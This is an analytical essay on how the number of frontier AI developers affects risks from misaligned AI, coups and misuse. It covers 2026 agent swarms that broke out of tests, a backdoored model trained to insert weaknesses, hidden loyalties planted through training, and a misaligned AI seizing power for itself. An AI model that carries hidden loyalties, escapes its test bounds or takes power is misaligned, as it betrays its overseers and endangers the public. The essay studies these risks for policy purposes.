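No industry structure is the safest in every scenario. Moving from five developers to one would make it easier to limit customers or monitor a network of agents, but it would also remove the rivals that might resist a single dominant AI. A two-year lead is the best condition for fixing a dangerous internal model, though it also makes a decisive strategic advantage hardest to prevent.

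The AI industry in 2026 most closely matches the column for five developers with a one-month lead. Of the four scenarios, the one involving AI copies inside a company fits those conditions best. It requires no further change in the market, but it does require AI with abilities and goals that nobody has yet demonstrated. Harm from many systems could occur in almost any market, so data on market concentration are little help in estimating how likely it is.

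### The breaches of 2026

OpenAI was testing the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Meta and Google also had breaches, in tests run by the same outside company.

These cases are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers, and therefore before it appears in market-share figures. Testing can be just as dangerous as release, because testers often give agents powerful tools and difficult tasks. Many safety rules nevertheless treat release as the moment when danger begins.

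The Hugging Face attack also weakens one of Barnett's replies. In 2023 he could say that nobody had seen copies of a model coordinate, but a group of agents has now attacked a company together. The attack is still weak evidence that copies share lasting goals of their own, since agents may cooperate only because it helps with their assigned task, and stop when the task ends.

The tests at Meta and Google point to a kind of concentration that counting developers misses. Two companies can compete and train separate models but still hire the same evaluator. If that evaluator's test environment has a gap, both companies' tests have it. A concentration index for evaluators, based on how many frontier developers each one tests, could reach 10,000, the score for a monopoly, even while the market for models looked fairly competitive.

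A shared evaluator can compare models under the same conditions, recognise a problem it has seen elsewhere and correct its methods for every client at once. Few organisations have the skills for this work, so developers may not have much choice. Amodei proposed sending evaluators to work inside every frontier company, but if they all came from one organisation and relied on the same tools, they could all miss the same problems. Using two evaluators with separately built test environments would cost more, but one might catch what the other missed.

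The breaches provide much less evidence about catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to an existential disaster into stages: an AI has to cause real-world effects, the effects have to spread widely, attempts to intervene have to fail, and recovery has to become impossible. They warn that evidence for one stage is not automatically evidence for the whole path. The breaches reached the first stage. People then noticed them, and OpenAI was able to pause its work.

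The reported breaches don't establish a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without trouble. Ten thousand safe tests for every breach would suggest a much lower risk than ten would. Breaking into a website also doesn't show that an agent could survive being shut down, pay for its own computers or outwit a government. The breaches are most worrying for what they suggest about the companies, which are some of the richest and most closely watched developers in the world and still failed to keep their agents inside a test.

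### Does supervising a few developers make up for shared flaws?

Barnett thought that a few developers would be easier to control than many, and that this might roughly offset the risk of a base model's flaws spreading to the systems built on it.

Suppose 1,000 products run on foundation models, and each newly trained model has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. In a concentrated industry, all the products use the same model. Inspectors can focus on it, so they catch a flaw 80 percent of the time. In a dispersed industry, fifty developers each supply 20 products. Inspectors have to divide their attention among the developers and catch only 30 percent of flaws.

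| | Average number of flawed products | Chance that all 1,000 are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, well inspected | 20 | 2% |
| Fifty models with independent flaws | 70 | practically zero |
| Fifty models that all have the same flaw or none | 70 | practically zero, but a 10% chance that about 700 are |

On average, the concentrated industry has fewer than a third as many flawed products as the industry with fifty independent models. But it also has a 2 percent chance that every product fails at once, which practically never happens with independent models. Barnett's two effects don't simply cancel, because if society can cope with 70 flawed products but not with 1,000, the industry with fifty models is safer despite its worse average.

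In the last row, developers tend to make the same mistakes, so dispersal loses the benefit of inspection and adds little protection. A 10 percent chance of 700 flawed products is worse for most purposes than a 2 percent chance of 1,000. Real models are probably somewhere between the two dispersed cases, though the experiments on shared errors didn't test for dangerous flaws.

One commenter on Barnett's essay gave an example in which independence between AI systems would matter a great deal. Suppose AI systems commanded a country's military units, and a fault led one of them to stage a coup. The other units could resist if their systems had been developed separately and rarely shared faults, but not if every unit used the same base model. The market may not provide independent systems, so a government that wanted this protection would have to make sure they were available to buy.

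Barnett's argument also depends on inspectors catching flaws. If they caught only 30 percent in the concentrated industry too, it would average 70 flawed products like the others, and the chance of all 1,000 failing would rise to 7 percent. Oversight of AI companies so far has been closer to the 30 percent case than to the 80 percent case. Most American rules require disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, and the 2026 breaches happened at companies that governments could easily have inspected. Having few developers makes good supervision cheaper, but it does not ensure that governments will provide it.

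Supervision would also help far more in some scenarios than in others. Inspectors inside five companies could see how many copies of a model were doing research, what those copies had access to and which model was checking them, so they would have a reasonable chance of preventing something like *AI 2027*. The same inspectors could approve every model in Critch's production web and still miss the problem, because each model would be doing what its owner asked. To notice it, somebody would have to watch the many thousands of companies using the models.

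## Scenarios in which people use AI to seize power or cause mass harm

An AI that does what its owner asks is still dangerous if the owner wants to overthrow a government or start an epidemic. A coup is easiest when a few people control the strongest AI and nobody else has anything comparable. An epidemic is more likely when millions of people can use an AI that helps make pathogens, because only one of them has to want to start one. A developer that keeps a powerful model to itself therefore makes an epidemic less likely but may make a coup easier.

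### Coups that need no accomplices

Seizing power illegally usually takes a lot of help. When hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take control in August 1991, the special forces they had chosen to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could remove this protection, even in established democracies.

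Their argument starts from the fact that soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, leak it to a journalist or carry it out badly. If a head of state replaced them with AI systems trained to obey whoever was in charge, the systems would do none of these things. Each replacement could look sensible at the time, since the AI might be cheaper and faster, and armies have good reasons to want reliable obedience. But each one would also leave fewer people whom the leader had to persuade to carry out an illegal order.

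An army of machines that openly obeyed a plotter would alarm other politicians, so he might prefer a *hidden loyalty*. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him. The model would behave normally in tests, the armed forces would buy it, and it would act for him only when it had an opportunity. If it helped build its successor, it could also pass the loyalty on. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, so the plotter might not need the loyalty of most of the army's systems.

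In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. The behaviour is very different from a hidden loyalty to one person that lasts through years of varied work, but the result means a buyer can't assume that ordinary training would remove such a loyalty.

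A few executives or officials could keep sole access to the strongest AI and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. In the *AI 2027* scenario, one company runs 300,000 copies of a model. Whoever controlled those copies would have more expert labour than most intelligence agencies have.

The argument is about future AI systems. Armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people, and even a brilliant plan for a coup would need people to carry it out. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* also replied that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself instead of leaving it with the plotters.

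### Which steps need a concentrated market

| What the plotter needs | Who could arrange it | Does it require a concentrated market? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI in place of soldiers and officials | A head of state or senior commander | No. Any capable supplier would do, and so might an open-weight model |
| A hidden loyalty | Whoever controls training at one developer, or a spy inside it | No, but it spreads further if the state buys from only one developer |
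| Sole access to the strongest AI | Senior people at the leading developer, or officials who control it | It requires a long lead, including over rivals' unreleased models |

A government can replace its own staff with AI in a market with fifty developers. It might find this easier than in a market with only a few, because if most of the fifty refused to supply an AI that obeyed illegal orders, one of the others would probably agree.

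If an army divides its systems equally among five models trained separately by different developers, a hidden loyalty planted at one developer affects only a fifth of the systems. But that fifth could still be enough to seize power if the other systems had no instructions to resist.

Whether one company has sole access to the strongest AI depends on how far it leads its competitors. In September 2026, at least judging by their released models, OpenAI and Anthropic were too close for either to count on having such access for long.

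### One national project or several

A government could also create sole access deliberately. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. The same research group published the coup paper, so its concern about power isn't independent support for that paper.

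A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, which should improve safety if the models of AI races are right. Forethought thinks this benefit could be smaller than it seems, because regulation could slow a race among several companies, and competition also gives them reasons to expose each other's faults and publish safety research.

Merging the companies might also lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time for safety work. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most chips together had about three and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. It might also be politically hard to stop a project created to beat China at the crucial moment, however far ahead it was.

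Security has a similar trade-off. A government can protect one project more easily than five, and the project could use the government's best defences. But a single project would be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and with more effort. It could also employ more people than the companies it replaced, giving spies more people to recruit.

Forethought is most worried that the project would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. Few people outside the project would know enough to expose a hidden loyalty in its models, and the project would work closely with the president's administration. A law could require the project to share its models and accept checks, but Forethought doubts that these rules would hold once the project became extremely powerful.

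Forethought's best guess is that one project would be worse than several, though it calls the question very unclear. The answer depends largely on whether a catastrophe from misaligned AI or a seizure of power seems more likely. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who puts it at 50 percent and thinks one project would race less could accept Forethought's points about power and still prefer a single project.

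*AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that several AI projects would ease much of the worry about a single dominant one. It argues that if one project does dominate, how to govern it may be the highest-stakes constitutional question in history.

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) offers a different reason for public ownership. Frontier models are expensive and lose their value within months, so the companies may never earn lasting profits. The article proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail. Investors had not rejected Anthropic by that autumn, when they paid roughly $79 billion for its shares. Public ownership alone wouldn't prevent a coup by the government, so democratic control would have to give parliament and the courts real power over the laboratories.

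The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the American government will gradually take control of AI companies while leaving them in private hands. At first it would ask for information and test results. Later it could restrict who may use a model, and then bring developers into classified work and direct some of their computing power. It would probably seize the companies outright only after a crisis. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government 30 days with a new model before release. Beijing already has many ways to steer its companies, and a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs.

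If this forecast is right, counting developers would not reveal the change, because five companies could remain separate and compete for customers while one government decided what all of them could release.

### When dangerous capabilities spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2019 what would have happened if physicists had found a way to make nuclear bombs from ordinary materials. Most people would never have built one, but a few would have, and no police force could have watched everybody. Some researchers fear that AI could do something similar for biological weapons. If each of N people has an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, then

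chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each user of an AI model independently has a one in ten million chance of using it to cause mass harm in a given year. The chance that at least one user does so that year is 0.01 percent with 1,000 users and 63 percent with ten million.

In reality, p depends on the safeguards. A developer can refuse suspicious requests and ban users while its model runs only on its own servers, but not once people can download the model. One open-weight release can therefore spread a capability further than fifty developers that keep their models on their own servers. An attacker also needs materials and practical skill, which a model can't supply.

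People who favour wide release reply that most users of a powerful model are potential defenders. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure the *marginal* risk of an open model, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with search engines and closed models. They found that many studies of misuse hadn't done this. The standard is reasonable, but marginal risk can change with each generation of models, because a new model may give help that no search engine could.

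For software, there is also a mathematical case for giving defenders strong tools. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find and repair a share *d*. Attackers then have this many flaws they can use:

usable flaws = 100 × a × (1 − d)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If both sides find 10 percent, attackers can use nine flaws. If both find 50 percent, attackers can use 25, but if both find 99 percent, they can use only about one. Better tools for everybody can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe described in 2019. Giving defenders a head start avoids much of the dangerous middle period. If defenders have found 90 percent of the flaws when attackers have found 10 percent, attackers can use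 only one.

The case for broad access to AI models assumes that people install software fixes quickly, but hospitals and factories often don't. The case is much stronger for cyber tools than for help with pathogens, because a software company can send out a fix within hours, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and some people refuse it.

Wide release may also spread power less than its supporters hope. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that closed models may stay ahead and that people need capital to profit from open ones. Publishing a model's weights could give a terrorist all the help he needs, since one good set of instructions might be enough. It could still leave a small country almost as weak against a superpower as before, because the country would also need enough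 chips to run the model on a huge scale.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tried to give defenders a head start.

| Model | Who had access first |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Vetted organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme |
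| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Approved teams at vetted organisations in Google's Fairwind programme |

The restrictions differed in length. Anthropic gave the general public no access to Mythos for months. OpenAI gave Daybreak members access to Astra before paying users (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). In November it added a specialised model for finding software flaws, also through Daybreak (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Google announced Argon on 30 September without a date for public release (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*).

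The head start probably did some good. Google says that Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use around the world (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Vetted defenders also got a version without the usual safeguards, which makes sense because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to someone trying to prevent them.

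But each company chose whom to trust. A small hospital or a foreign university might have needed the model as much as a large technology company did, but the terms didn't let a Fairwind partner share its access with them. That rule reduces leaks, but it means every outsider who wants access has to ask Google.

A tool that finds software flaws so they can be repaired can also be used to plan attacks. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A release policy meant to protect software had apparently helped one state prepare for cyber attacks. This is a mild form of the sole access in the coup argument. The advantage was limited because many organisations had Mythos, and OpenAI and Google had strong cyber models of their own within months.

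Outsiders can also influence access to a model. The US government temporarily restricted Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the concern. Anthropic said the problem was too limited to justify a broad restriction. Amazon may have been right, but it was also Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor, and there was no settled procedure for resolving the dispute.

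How much a restricted release concentrates power depends largely on how long it lasts. A restriction of a few weeks gives software companies time to fix flaws in their products, and the chosen users gain only a brief advantage. A permanent list of trusted users could leave everyone else a generation of models behind, although that may be justified when the restricted capability is help with pathogens.

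### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

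For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safety measures, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable ones. The table has the five risks with the highest average severity.

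| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this group means very little because the severity scores are almost identical, and the 95 percent confidence interval for power centralisation, 12 to 25 percent, includes the estimates for all the others. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyber attacks at 26.8 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent.

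Experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues thought practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert said power centralisation is hard to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "practical measures" vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

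The 18 percent figure covers more than coups. The full category is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which includes growing inequality as well as dictatorship. A $100 billion loss would also count as catastrophic, though it is a far smaller disaster than a permanent tyranny.

The experts also had no record of accurate forecasting. Some volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Other research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The study is good evidence that informed people take both concentrated power and widespread misuse seriously. It can't show whether having more developers would be safer, because the experts didn't compare industries with different numbers of developers.

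### Sharing access, auditing models and limiting orders

Several remedies would work with two developers or twenty.

| Remedy | Effect on the risk of a coup | Effect on the risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The leader must sell access to nearly its best models | More people have AI that could help them resist | The seller can still watch for misuse and ban users |
| The leader must sell older weights to rival developers | Limits the leader's advantage | Thieves have more places to steal weights from |
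| Governments buy from several developers | A hidden loyalty reaches fewer systems | Little effect |
| Outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties | Makes secret training harder to get away with | Little effect, unless they also test safeguards |
| Models refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them | Restores some of the protection that staff now provide | Helps until somebody trains the refusals away |

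Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If it grew tenfold each year, a rival that bought the weights would be at most about a year behind. Forethought also describes a central project limited to pre-training and testing models. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

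Both ideas would spread power, but the companies would build on the same model and could inherit the same flaw or hidden loyalty. A developer that only sells access can also cut a customer off, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, so shared access is a much better protection if a law guarantees it.

Auditors need far more access than customers have to find a loyalty hidden in a model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it requests failed. Auditors would probably do worse in a real case, because someone plotting to seize power would try much harder to hide a model's loyalty than Anthropic's researchers tried to hide the goal. An auditor who answers only to the government would also offer poor protection against a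 plot by that government.

Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over payment and permitted uses. This could spread some of AI's profits and give these producers a say in how companies use their work. They will have less leverage if developers can train mostly on synthetic data, and collective bargaining would do little to stop a general from using an obedient AI to seize power.

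Limits on which orders an AI will follow address the coup argument most directly, because they would let it refuse as a soldier can. In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A coup plotter would be more likely to use a specialised military model than the public version of Claude.

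A dispute that became public in February 2026 showed how hard it is to agree on such limits. Anthropic supplied Claude for classified government work but refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon thought a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful uses. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry, and then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

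Both sides had a point. A company that can veto a government's decisions has a lot of power that nobody voted for. But a government that can remove every limit from its AI could eventually have no staff left who might refuse an order. Competition makes the second risk worse, because a government that one developer turns down can try another. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would prevent this and leave the decision to elected representatives.

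Whoever controls a model's training could still remove the limits. Developers could make that harder by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's loyalties or refusals, and by keeping records that outside auditors can read. These controls would need to be in place before AI replaces many soldiers and officials, while a leader who wants to break the rules still needs other people's help.
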